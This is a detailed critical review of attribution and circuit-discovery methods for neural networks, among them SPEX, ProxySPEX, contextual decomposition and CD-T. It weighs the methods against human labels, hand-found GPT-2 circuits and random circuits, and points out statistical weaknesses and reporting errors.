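Exact values for the Shapley-type indices and the three-way split require the output for every subset of the parts. Ten parts have 1,024 subsets, twenty have about a million, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. If random values replace the missing parts, each subset also needs many runs. Aghilar and colleagues give a bound showing that 738 runs are enough to estimate one subset's error to within 0.05 with 95% probability, if the error always lies between 0 and 1. An inaccuracy of 0.05 in every subset's estimate can lead to an inaccuracy of 0.2 in the redundant and synergistic scores.

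Testing only some contexts also introduces a bias, because the context with the smallest gain may be left out, which makes a part look more unique than it is.

SPEX avoids most of this work by assuming that only a few interactions are large and that each involves only a few parts. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) applied the same idea earlier to the Möbius expansion. With K non-zero terms and n parts, the number of runs its algorithm needs is proportional to K times n. But a Möbius term for five parts adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so independent noise of size 1 in each output becomes noise of about 5.7 in the term. Kang and colleagues report that this noise makes the algorithm fail in practice.

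They use the Fourier transform instead:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · sum over all subsets S of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · Y(S)

where |S ∩ T| is the number of parts that S and T share. Each coefficient is half the difference between two averages, one over subsets that contain an even number of T's members and one over subsets that contain an odd number. Averaging over so many outputs keeps the noise small. For a pair, four times the coefficient is the average of its interaction over all contexts, which is 3.5 for A and B in the example. Once the large coefficients are known, simple formulas convert them into Möbius terms or any of the Shapley-type indices.

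SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. Choose which inputs to mask so that the coefficients fall into groups (256 in the main experiments) and the outputs reveal the sum of each group. Because few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat with shifted masks. Each shift reverses the sign of some coefficients, depending on which parts their subsets contain, so the pattern of signs identifies the subset. An error-correcting code, of a type common in digital communications, helps to recover the pattern despite noise.
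3. Form the groups in three different ways. Subtract each coefficient found from the other groups that contain it, and look again for groups with one large coefficient.

With the settings of the main experiments, the method takes 31,488 runs for 93 to 215 inputs and 43,008 runs for about 1,000 to 2,000 inputs. Earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs. The method saves no runs when there are very few inputs. For 11 inputs, the planned number of runs is 16,128, although there are only 2,048 subsets.

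Kang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words rate "never" and "fails" as positive, whereas SPEX finds that the two words are positive in combination. To test SPEX more generally, they masked words at random and measured how much of the variation in the model's output the fitted function explained. They call this "faithfulness", but it differs from the faithfulness of a circuit, which is the share of performance the circuit keeps. On film reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX explained 87% of the variation, compared with 66% for the best method without interactions. On reviews of more than 1,000 words, the figures were 71% and 59%. The advantage was smaller on some harder tasks, such as a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, where the figures were 48% and 44% for passages of 256 to 511 words.

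### Using hierarchy to reduce the cost further

Tens of thousands of runs still take a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of parts has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too.

To test this assumption, they took the groups of parts with the largest SPEX coefficients and removed one part at a time from each group. More than 80% of the resulting subsets also had coefficients among the largest. They used 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They ran SPEX until it explained over 90% of the variation, so the result may not apply to models or inputs that SPEX fits poorly.

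ProxySPEX runs the model on random subsets and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the output. Gradient boosting adds up many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. A tree that splits on whether A is present and, if it is, on whether B is present can represent an interaction between A and B. Training is likely to find this interaction if A also has some effect by itself. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, and about 200 of them are enough to preserve the fit. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Including the time to fit the trees, it was about three times as fast on a small language model and five times as fast on a larger model for images and text.

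ProxySPEX works poorly when interactions are not hierarchical. In a simulation, Butler and colleagues made the output depend on whether the number of working parts in certain groups of five was odd or even. No single part changes the average output of such a function, so a tree has no useful first split. The XOR example from Aghilar and colleagues is easier, even though all its lower-order Möbius terms are zero. A quarter of the subsets that contain A also contain the other two inputs, so including A changes the average output.

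Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads. They removed random subsets of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Meta's open-weight language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and recorded its accuracy on 120 history questions. The 5,000 ablations took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on 111 other questions. At every size tested, it was more accurate than models reduced with a linear fit or with the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in the last layers than in the first.

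This is useful evidence that interactions help to predict the effect of removing many heads, but the test set has only 111 questions, so the standard error at an accuracy of 70% is about 4 percentage points. The random subsets also keep about 48 of the 96 heads on average, so the scores mostly describe how heads interact when about half of the others are removed. Interactions in the intact network may be different.

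Sanchez and Yu (2026) raise a different objection in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. They say that researchers find complex interactions between words hard to interpret, and that people who read the same SPEX output may disagree about what it means. Yu worked on both SPEX and ProxySPEX.

### Higher-order surrogates

ProxySPEX is a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts how another model's output changes when parts of that other model change. The simplest surrogate for component ablation is a linear regression. Component Attribution via Regression (COAR), a method from 2024, removes random sets of components and fits one weight per component, so it assumes that the components' effects add up. Adding a weight for every pair or triple would allow for interactions, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

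*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (Laatu, Bal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear regression with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, a small neural network that learns a smooth curve for each connection. The paper follows a method that Mammeri and Gagné presented at a workshop in 2025. The interaction score for a pair is the surrogate's second derivative with respect to both members, and the score for a triple is the third derivative with respect to all three, which is 1 if the surrogate is the product xyz.

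In the study by Laatu and colleagues, the parts are inputs, not internal components. The models classify jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from collisions. The researchers slightly changed the properties of up to 32 particles per jet, and used 50,000 such changes to fit a separate surrogate model that approximates the classifier's output for each jet. For the Particle Transformer, which receives information about pairs of particles as an additional input, the surrogate typically explained 99% of the variation in the output. For an ordinary transformer of the same depth, it explained 85% to 88%.

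They then compared the scores with a quantity from physics that depends on two particles' shares of the jet's momentum and the angle between them. For jets with two main branches, the rank correlation was about 0.3 for the Particle Transformer and about zero for the ordinary transformer. The correlations for triples were weaker. The Particle Transformer receives the angles between particles directly, so some agreement on pairs is unsurprising.

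Like the gradients in EAP, these derivatives may not predict the effect of completely removing a part. They can also be inaccurate even when the surrogate fits well. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(10x) · sin(10y) · sin(10z) to a surrogate changes its output by at most 0.01 but can change its third derivative by 10. Laatu and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising surrogates that are not smooth, but they check the fit only on outputs, not on the interactions.

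## Tests against human labels and expert judgement

The simplest way to check an attribution method is to compare its scores with what people think should matter. Researchers have compared contextual decomposition scores with sentiment labels, grammatical rules and medical criteria, and have asked people which explanations they trust. Agreement shows that the scores are plausible, but not that they describe what the network computes, because a network can produce the right answer for reasons that no person would give.

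Singh and colleagues examined an ImageNet network that recognised a hockey puck. According to their hierarchical scores, the player's skates also counted towards "puck", and "puck" stood out from the other likely classes only after the search had joined the skate to the puck. A person asked to mark the evidence would probably mark the puck alone. If the network relies on the skates, an accurate attribution would disagree with that person.

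### Words, phrases and negation

Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs on two sets of reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains film reviews with a sentiment label for each phrase as well as for the whole review. The other set came from Yelp, where the average review has 160 words, but they computed scores only for reviews of up to 40 words.

They first compared each word's score with its coefficient in a logistic regression, a simple model that gives every word a fixed weight. The table shows the correlations.

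| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Leave-one-out (replace the word's embedding with zeros) | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition (an earlier LSTM method) | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |

Contextual decomposition's word scores had the highest correlation with the regression coefficients on SST and the second highest on Yelp. The coefficients are a reasonable guide to which words are positive, since the regression classified 83.2% of the SST reviews correctly, compared with 87.2% for the LSTM. But an LSTM can treat a word differently in different contexts, so even a perfect explanation of it would not correlate perfectly with the regression's fixed weights.

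The next tests therefore used phrases whose parts have opposite sentiments. The phrase "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review, is negative, but "favorite" has a coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, whereas contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp data for other short phrases that contain a part with the opposite sentiment. The other methods gave positive and negative parts almost the same distribution of scores, but contextual decomposition gave them clearly different distributions.

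They repeated the test on SST with longer phrases, which made up between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite label to the full review. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive from negative phrases with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 1 when the two groups don't overlap. It was 0.74 for contextual decomposition, 0.61 for the gradient, 0.58 for leave-one-out, 0.33 for integrated gradients and 0 for cell decomposition. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

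Part of this advantage comes from what each method measures. Jin and colleagues point out that removing "interesting" from a sentence that contains "not interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so leave-one-out gives "interesting" a negative score. That score correctly describes the effect of removing the word. Contextual decomposition credits a word mainly with what it does alone, and the label "positive" for "favorite" also describes the word alone. The test therefore suits contextual decomposition better than the other methods, even if all of them describe the network accurately.

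The negation test is more informative. Murdoch and colleagues collected short SST phrases beginning with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" (positive) and "isn't very interesting" (negative). From the score of each phrase they subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negates, which leaves the interaction between them. The interactions for positive and negative phrases were clearly separate and among the largest of any kind. Leave-one-out, the only other method compared that can produce such a score, gave overlapping results around zero. If a network scores "isn't" and "bad" as negative but "isn't a bad film" as positive, it must combine the words non-additively, so here the human label does constrain what the network computes. Murdoch and colleagues present these results as plots, without an error rate.

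### Phrase labels and sampled contexts

Jin and colleagues compared scores with the SST labels for all phrases, not just those that contradict their surroundings. They used an LSTM and BERT, neither trained on the phrase labels. They tested their sampling version of contextual decomposition and a simpler method, sampling and occlusion. The simpler method samples contexts in the same way, but replaces the phrase with blank tokens and averages the change in the output. The table shows the correlations with the human labels.

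| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition, original rules | 0.473 | 0.307 |
| Contextual decomposition, rules of Singh and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.370 |
| Occlusion in the original sentence | 0.490 | 0.408 |
| Integrated gradients combined with Shapley values | 0.540 | 0.599 |
| The network's output for the phrase alone | 0.559 | 0.489 |
| Contextual decomposition with sampled contexts | 0.566 | 0.602 |
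| Occlusion with sampled contexts | 0.565 | 0.663 |

Without sampling, contextual decomposition did worse than plain occlusion on both models. This does not contradict the earlier results, because Murdoch and colleagues had selected phrases that oppose their context, where occlusion is weakest.

Feeding only the phrase to the network and using the output as its score also beat unsampled contextual decomposition on both models. Because this baseline ignores the rest of the sentence, its success suggests that agreement with the labels mostly depends on how well a score describes a phrase apart from its context, so the labels are a poor test of how well a method explains a prediction about a whole sentence.

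The two versions of occlusion differ only in the sampling, so averaging over contexts explains the rise in agreement with the labels from 0.408 to 0.663 on BERT. When both methods used sampled contexts, contextual decomposition, which also splits the activations, did no better than occlusion on the LSTM and did worse on BERT.

### Do the explanations help people?

Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students at their own university, who had all taken a machine learning class, to pick the more accurate of two networks from explanations of their predictions. They made the weaker network by randomly shuffling some of the stronger one's weights. This lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on SST, from 97.7% to 79.6% on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet. Every question included one example that only the stronger network had classified correctly and one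 that only the weaker network had, so students could not choose a network just by checking which predictions were right.

On SST, the students did better than chance only with hierarchical explanations or plain contextual decomposition. Hierarchical explanations were significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not significantly better than plain contextual decomposition. The methods performed similarly on MNIST. On ImageNet, the students did better than chance only with hierarchical explanations, but the advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). Each student answered three questions per method and dataset, so there were 33 answers for each method on each dataset, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

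The students also ranked four explanations of the same prediction by how much each led them to trust the network. Hierarchical explanations had an average rank of 3.5 on ImageNet, where 4 was best, and ranked significantly higher than all the others on both ImageNet and SST. However, the network had classified all of these examples correctly, so the experiment could not show whether the explanations would lower people's trust in a wrong prediction. A method that makes every prediction look sensible would do well on this test.

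In a similar ranking that Jin and colleagues ran with BERT, occlusion with sampled contexts ranked significantly higher than the hierarchical explanations that had ranked first in the earlier study. On an LSTM that extracts relations between people and organisations, their sampling version of contextual decomposition ranked well above the original.

In the first version of their paper, Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T with another eleven graduate students, using BERT models that classify film reviews and news articles (the AGNews dataset). With LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for scoring inputs, the students were no better than chance at identifying the more accurate model. They did better with CD-T. Compared with integrated gradients, they did about as well on film reviews but less well on news. CD-T's average trust rank was 2.1, where 1 was best, similar to or slightly better than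 that of integrated gradients. The weaker models were much worse than in the earlier study, with accuracies of 60.9% and 66.7% compared with 92.4% and 95.1% for the stronger models, so the choice should have been easier.

Hsu and colleagues also list the phrases with the highest CD-T scores for each news topic and describe all of them as fitting their topic. Many do, but the phrases for world news include agency credits for AFP and the Canadian Press, and two passages about investors. Readers cannot tell from the list alone whether CD-T scored these phrases wrongly or the network learned that some agencies mostly supply world news, in which case the scores are right.

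### Grammatical rules

Linguists can often say which letters of a word carry a grammatical feature. In the Spanish "económicas", for example, the "a" marks the feminine and the "s" the plural. Godin and colleagues used such annotations for 278 word-feature pairs in Finnish, 340 in Spanish and 137 in Swedish. They trained a convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM to predict the features, without marking where the word parts begin and end. For each pair, they checked whether the highest-scoring letters were the ones the linguists had marked.

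Among unbroken sequences of the right length, the marked letters ranked first or second in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and network. This is far above chance. In a ten-letter word with a one-letter ending, two random guesses would include the right letter 20% of the time. With any combination of letters allowed, the figures were above 67% for Spanish and Swedish and above 50% for Finnish.

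The disagreements are harder to interpret. In the Finnish "olivat" ("were"), the "i" marks the past tense. The highest-scoring letter was the "i" for the convolutional network but the "v" for the LSTM, though both predicted the past tense correctly. In Swedish, both networks relied on the ending "na" to predict the plural. Linguists do not count "na" as a plural ending, but it occurs only after one, so it always indicates a plural. An evaluation that counts only the linguists' answer as correct would treat this attribution as an error.

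Godin and colleagues also examined Spanish words that end in "a" but are not feminine, such as "gusta" ("likes"). The convolutional network classified 44 of them as feminine and 199 correctly as not feminine. The strongest evidence for the feminine was similar in both groups. They conclude that the network classifies a word as not feminine when there is enough evidence against the feminine, such as the verb stem "gust", but the difference in negative evidence between the groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.07).

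Jumelet and colleagues found that their LSTM treats the singular as the default, a larger departure from what a grammarian would expect. They also tested sentences with another noun between subject and verb, as in "The boys near the car greet". The table shows how often the full network favoured the correct verb and how often the subject's contribution alone did.

| Subject | Noun in between | Full network | Subject's share alone |
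|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2% | 93.0% |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2% | 90.3% |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 100% |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 100% |

Leaving out everything except the subject improves the result when the other noun could mislead the network, but worsens it when both nouns are singular. So the network takes part of its evidence for the singular from outside the subject, and although it usually gets singular verbs right, it does not rely only on the rule that a verb agrees with its subject.

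Either "he" or "she" can follow "The father likes the woman, because", so accuracy alone would reveal little about how the network handles pronouns. Jumelet and colleagues therefore measured how much each noun's contribution favoured "he" over "she". Nouns contributed more to the pronoun of their own gender, which suggests that the network connects the two. The network also had a male default, as the share attributed to the biases rather than to any word favoured "he" in every sentence. The output layer's bias was part of the reason (7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she"), but without it the share still favoured "he" in at least 92% of sentences with unambiguous nouns.

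The male default was clearest with occupations that have a gender stereotype. The full network gave "he" a higher probability than "she" in only 1.2% of sentences when both nouns were unambiguously female, but in 84.6% when both were stereotypically female occupations. This is the best evidence for the default because it comes from the network's output and does not depend on how the decomposition attributes that output. "He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text, so here, unlike with the verbs, the default is also the more common form.

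Jumelet and colleagues say their results for plural verbs show a strong causal relation between subject and verb. But they calculated these results from the subject's share of the final state and did not rerun the network with other words changed. The causal claim therefore depends on the decomposition being right.

### Pathology reports

In the first version of the CD-T paper, Hsu and colleagues trained BERT on 2,907 pathology reports for patients at the University of California, San Francisco, who had their prostates removed because of cancer. The model had to identify the primary Gleason score, which grades the most common tumour pattern, and was right for 85.8% of the reports.

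The reports usually contain the answer. A typical one includes "gleason score 4 + 3 = 7", where 4 is the primary score. The model therefore has to find a number that a pathologist has already assigned, rather than judge the tumour itself.

Hsu and colleagues built one circuit with CD-T and another with path patching. They counted each head at each token position as a separate unit, so BERT's 144 heads and 512 positions give 73,728 units. The CD-T circuit contained 30 of these.

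| Circuit | Units | Share of the full model's logit for the correct score |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 30 | 46.0% |
| Path patching | 18 | 41.9% |
| Random | 30 | 1.26% |
| Random | 18 | 1.08% |

Both circuits did far better than random ones, which is good evidence that they contain units that matter for the task. The comparison between the two methods is less clear, because the CD-T circuit is two thirds larger and its lead is only 4.1 percentage points. The measure is also a plain ratio of logits, without the fully ablated model as a baseline, so adding the same constant to every logit would change the ratio but not the model's predictions. If the full model's logit is 4 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 50%, but adding 4 to both makes it 75%.

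To describe what the circuit does, Hsu and colleagues selected the words that each group of heads attended to unusually strongly, and clustered them by meaning. Numbers and punctuation, biomedical terms, and helper words such as "grade" and "pattern" appeared at every level. The heads in layers 10 and 11, closest to the output, attended mainly to helper words and to symbols such as "+" and "=". The scores themselves became prominent only in layers 7 to 9.

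This pattern is plausible, since "+" and "grade" often stand next to the score. Earlier layers could copy the number to these neighbouring tokens, where later heads collect it. But Hsu and colleagues did not intervene on the model to test this explanation. The word clusters also come from attention weights, not from CD-T's scores, so they show which tokens a head attends to but not what information it takes from them.

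Sanchez and Yu report that expert urologists later reviewed CD-T's outputs. They say the highlighted text included criteria relevant to a Gleason diagnosis, and that the outputs helped the urologists distinguish better models from worse ones. They do not say how many urologists or reports were involved, or whether the reviewers knew which model was which. Neither version of the CD-T paper describes the review. Two of the method's co-authors, Anobel Odisho and Peter Carroll, work in the urology department at the same university, so it also matters whether the reviewers were independent. Without these details, the review adds little to the evidence.

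### The TRUST assessment

Sanchez and Yu discuss the review as part of TRUST, a 2026 framework that grades interpretation methods on five tiers. Each tier requires stronger independent evidence than the one before. The table gives their ratings of CD-T.

| Tier | Main requirement | Rating of CD-T |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model is accurate, and the explanation is faithful to it and useful for the task | Partial |
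| 2. Epistemic grounding | Independent experts can review the explanations efficiently, ideally in blinded tests with negative controls | Partial |
| 3. Semantic understanding | Explanations are stable and mean the same to everyone who uses them | Partial |
| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers | Partial |
| 5. Prospective validation | The explanations lead to new predictions that later experiments confirm | Unaddressed |

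Bin Yu co-authored CD-T and the original contextual decomposition, and also worked on the other three methods rated in the paper, so the ratings are not independent. They are also brief judgements without a numerical scale. But Yu has no obvious reason to understate the case for CD-T, so the criticisms are more credible than the praise.

Sanchez and Yu's main criticism is that a circuit of attention heads describes the flow of a computation and is not a clinical rationale. A urologist who doubts the model's answer for one patient would need to know which statement in the report led to it, in order to check whether, for instance, the model had mistaken the secondary score for the primary one. A list of heads and token positions does not provide this. Sanchez and Yu say there is no clear evidence that clinicians can consistently translate between circuits and clinical rationales, and they count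 this against CD-T on each of the first three tiers.

Iterative random forests, a method for finding interactions between variables that Yu also helped to develop, has faced two kinds of test that CD-T's results on medical text have not. In a study of heart disease, biologists reviewed the method's highest-ranked gene interactions, mixed with middle-ranked and random ones, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments then confirmed four of the five effects that the method had suggested. The review could have failed, because the biologists could have found the random interactions just as convincing, and the experiments tested the claims without relying on anyone's sense of what was plausible.

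## Tests against circuits found by hand and against random circuits

Experts can say which words or letters should matter to a model, but not which attention heads it uses. For heads, the closest thing to a known correct answer is a circuit that researchers have worked out by hand through experiments on the model. Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three tasks with such circuits, then compared the circuits CD-T found with random ones.

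### The three tasks

One task is indirect object identification, for which Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Another is the greater-than task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. The score is the probability of all later years minus the probability of the start year and all earlier ones, so it lies between −1 and 1. If the model gives 85% to later years, 5% to earlier ones and 10% to other words, it scores 0.80.

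Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01 and patching in the resulting activations. Several attention heads carry the start year to the last token, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) raise the probability of later years. The full model scored 0.817. It scored 0.727 with the patched activations everywhere outside the circuit, and −0.366 with them only inside the circuit. The last score is negative because a component that receives "01" promotes every year after 01, including many before the real start year. GPT-2 also uses the circuit on sentences of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicts later years.

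In docstring completion, the model receives a Python function and the start of its docstring, the text that documents the function's arguments. If the arguments are "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring already describes "load" and "size", the next name should be "files". The model is a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs.

| | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
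|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Four-layer model (32 heads) |
| Score | Logit difference between the two names | Probability of later years minus that of the others | Logit of the right argument minus the highest logit of a wrong one |
| Reference mean for splitting and ablating heads | Sentences with three random names | 100 sentences with impossible end years | Prompts with random argument names |
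| Examples used to find the circuit | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate examples used to evaluate it | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Heads in the hand-found circuit | 26 | 8 | 8 |

The four-layer model chooses the right argument 60% to 65% of the time, so Hsu and colleagues used only the prompts it answers correctly. GPT-2 small is right about 99% of the time on the other two tasks, and they used all the prompts for those tasks.

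### Recovering the known heads

Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, and with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each removal from gradients. They ran both methods on whole heads instead of connections, to match CD-T. They left out EAP-IG because it had performed about as well as EAP on these tasks and takes longer.

CD-T recovered the hand-found heads with an average ROC AUC of 97%. EAP did slightly worse on the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, and ACDC did no better than the other methods on any task. On the indirect-object task, a single ranking of GPT-2's heads with an ROC AUC of 97% would place the hand-found head above the other head in all but about 92 of the 3,068 possible pairs. Hsu and colleagues measured this slightly differently. Instead of using a single ranking, they varied the share of heads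 that CD-T adds in each round from 1% to 10% and ran a new search for each setting.

CD-T and EAP took seconds on one A100 graphics processor, while ACDC often took hours. Much of the gap between CD-T and ACDC probably comes from how the ACDC software works rather than from the methods themselves, because patching a head takes about as much compute as scoring it with CD-T.

Hsu and colleagues also compared the two circuits step by step for the indirect-object task. The table uses the sentence "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to".

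| Target | Token | Hand-found heads with high CD-T scores | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | "to" | Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0; negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10; backup name movers 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 | Five backup name movers are not listed |
| Name movers | "to" | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 | 8.6 is missing, and some other heads also look relevant |
| S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | Induction heads 5.5, 5.8 and 5.9; duplicate-token head 3.0 | 6.9 is missing, and 5.10 appears instead |
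| Induction heads | Second "John" | Duplicate-token head 3.0 | The score of 3.0 mostly drowns out those of 0.1 and 0.10 |
| Induction heads | "went" | Previous-token heads 4.11 and 2.2 | Some heads outside the hand-found circuit also score highly |

In total, they identify 17 of the 26 heads. This is good agreement, but they took the targets and token positions from the hand-found circuit instead of running the automatic search, so each step started from the right answer to the previous one. The automatic search would carry its mistakes forward. For example, if it selected 5.10 instead of 6.9, it would next look for heads that feed 5.10.

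Nobody tested whether head 5.10 performs the function that Wang and colleagues assign to 6.9. CD-T may have selected 5.10 wrongly, or it may have found a head that they missed. Patching 5.10 at the second "John" and measuring the effect on the S-inhibition heads would help decide between the two.

### Why a hand-found circuit is an imperfect reference

The reference lists contain some apparent errors. For the indirect-object task, Hsu and colleagues list head 11.0, but the negative name mover is 11.10. If the evaluation used the printed list, no method got credit for finding 11.10, and every method was expected to find 11.0, which Wang and colleagues never included. A method that ranked 11.0 last would lose 118 of the 3,068 pairs, or 3.8 percentage points. For greater-than, the list of eight heads includes 6.1, which Hanna and colleagues do not mention when they describe how they found the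 others.

The choice of which heads belong in a circuit matters more. Eight of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit are backup name movers. A method that perfectly measured each head's effect in the intact model could rank these backups low, which would reduce its ROC AUC. Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's advantage over the other methods to its finding these backup heads and the negative name movers.

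Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 of their 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and two of the induction heads, among others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of the 26-head reference circuit was off by 0.46. A search for the smallest circuit with the right logit difference would therefore not return the reference circuit.

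Shi and colleagues tested the hand-found circuits themselves against three strict criteria:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower.
- **Independence:** after a knockout, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to those of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. They added random paths to the circuit to get edges for comparison.

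The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. In the equivalence test, the ideal is for a circuit to score higher than the model on about half of prompts. The indirect-object circuit did so on 24%, the docstring circuit on 10% and the greater-than circuit on 7%. Removing about 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges, or 20% of the indirect-object circuit's, had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. The docstring circuit passed only the minimality test, and that result is unclear because, according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the random ones.

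Scoring a method against a hand-found circuit penalises it for finding a head that matters but that the circuit omits, and rewards it for selecting a head that doesn't matter but that the circuit includes. The ROC AUC of 97% therefore shows that CD-T can recover heads that researchers had already identified, on three narrow tasks in two small models. It is weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody has found a circuit, where the analyst also can't check the choice of threshold or reference dataset against a known circuit.

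### How much performance the circuits keep

A circuit's faithfulness can be measured without comparing the circuit to one found by hand. The table gives the results for the docstring task, with faithfulness values calculated from the reported scores.

| Circuit | Heads | Score | Faithfulness | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32 | 3.661 | 1 | 100% |
| Hand-found, extended | 11 | 3.524 | 0.98 | 66% |
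| CD-T | 9 | 3.235 | 0.93 | 57% |
| Hand-found | 8 | 2.884 | 0.87 | 54% |
| All heads ablated | 0 | −2.095 | 0 | 0% |

For CD-T, faithfulness is (3.235 + 2.095) / (3.661 + 2.095) = 0.93, yet the circuit gets 43% of the prompts wrong. Very high scores on some prompts can offset failures on others in the average. The score also compares the right argument only with other argument names, so the circuit can score well on a prompt where the most likely next token is an unrelated word. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from using only prompts that the full model gets right, since a circuit cannot gain correct answers on these prompts.

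Hsu and colleagues list ten heads in the CD-T circuit, but 1.4 appears twice, so there are nine distinct heads. Five of them (0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 3.0 and 3.6) belong to the hand-found circuit of eight heads. Nine heads chosen at random would include 2.25 of the eight on average. The other four CD-T heads include all three (0.1, 1.0 and 2.3) that the original researchers added to improve their circuit. CD-T therefore found eight of the eleven heads in the extended circuit, which a random choice of nine would do about once in 8,000 tries. This is stronger evidence for CD-T than its overlap with the original eight heads.

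CD-T missed heads 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0. It probably missed 0.2 and 0.4 because they appear to supply information about the layout of the docstring, which stays the same when the argument names change. Their outputs should then be close to the reference mean, so β is close to zero. Ablating them to the same mean would also do little harm, which may be why the circuit scores well without them.

The results for greater-than contain an error.

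| Circuit | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 | 99.2% |
| Hand-found heads, all MLPs kept | 0.768 | 98.9% |
| CD-T heads, all MLPs kept | 0.761 | 98.1% |
| Hand-found circuit, most MLPs ablated | 0.727 | Not given |
| All heads ablated | −2.095 | 0% |

A score of −2.095 is impossible here, because the difference between two probabilities cannot be below −1. The number was probably copied from the docstring results, where it also appears and is possible because logit differences have no lower limit. The version that Hsu and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025 still contains it. Without the correct value, readers cannot calculate this circuit's faithfulness. The printed number would give 0.98, a true value of −1 would give 0.97 and a true value of 0 would give 0.93. The error does not affect the comparison of raw scores, in which CD-T's heads do almost as well as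 the hand-found ones.

Hsu and colleagues also added heads one at a time, in order of importance, and tracked faithfulness. CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks. They left ACDC out of this comparison because it was too slow, although the abstract claims an advantage over "the baselines". The circuits found by hand did better than CD-T and EAP circuits of the same size.

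They describe circuits with a faithfulness of 1 as perfectly replicating the model's behaviour, but faithfulness can pass 1 before a circuit is complete. Suppose four heads change the score by +2, +2, +1 and −1.5, and the score is 0 without them. The full model scores 3.5. Adding the heads in this order gives faithfulness values of 0.57, 1.14, 1.43 and 1. Faithfulness passes 1 at the second head because the circuit still lacks the head that lowers the score. Another incomplete circuit could score exactly 3.5 and still be wrong on different prompts from the full model.

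### Comparison with random circuits

A high faithfulness score is less impressive if a random set of heads would score as well. Shi and colleagues designed a test for this:

1. Choose a proportion q*, such as 0.9.
2. Assume that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit with a probability below q*.
3. Draw random circuits of a given size and count how many the circuit beats.
4. Reject the assumption if so many wins would be unlikely under it, using a one-sided binomial test.

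The test used 100 random circuits, with q* = 0.9 and a significance level of 5%. By the binomial formula, a circuit must beat at least 96 of them to pass. Larger random circuits make the test harder because they contain more of the components that matter.

Hsu and colleagues set q* to 0.8, which means that a circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 80% of the random circuits, by any margin. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.95 could pass even if most of the random circuits scored 0.94. The test therefore doesn't show that the circuits are "80% more faithful than random circuits", as the abstract describes them.

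| Task | Size of CD-T circuit | Largest random circuits that CD-T beats at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.4% | About 60% of the model |
| Greater-than | 5.5% | About 60% of the model |
| Docstring | 31.3% | About 80% of the model |

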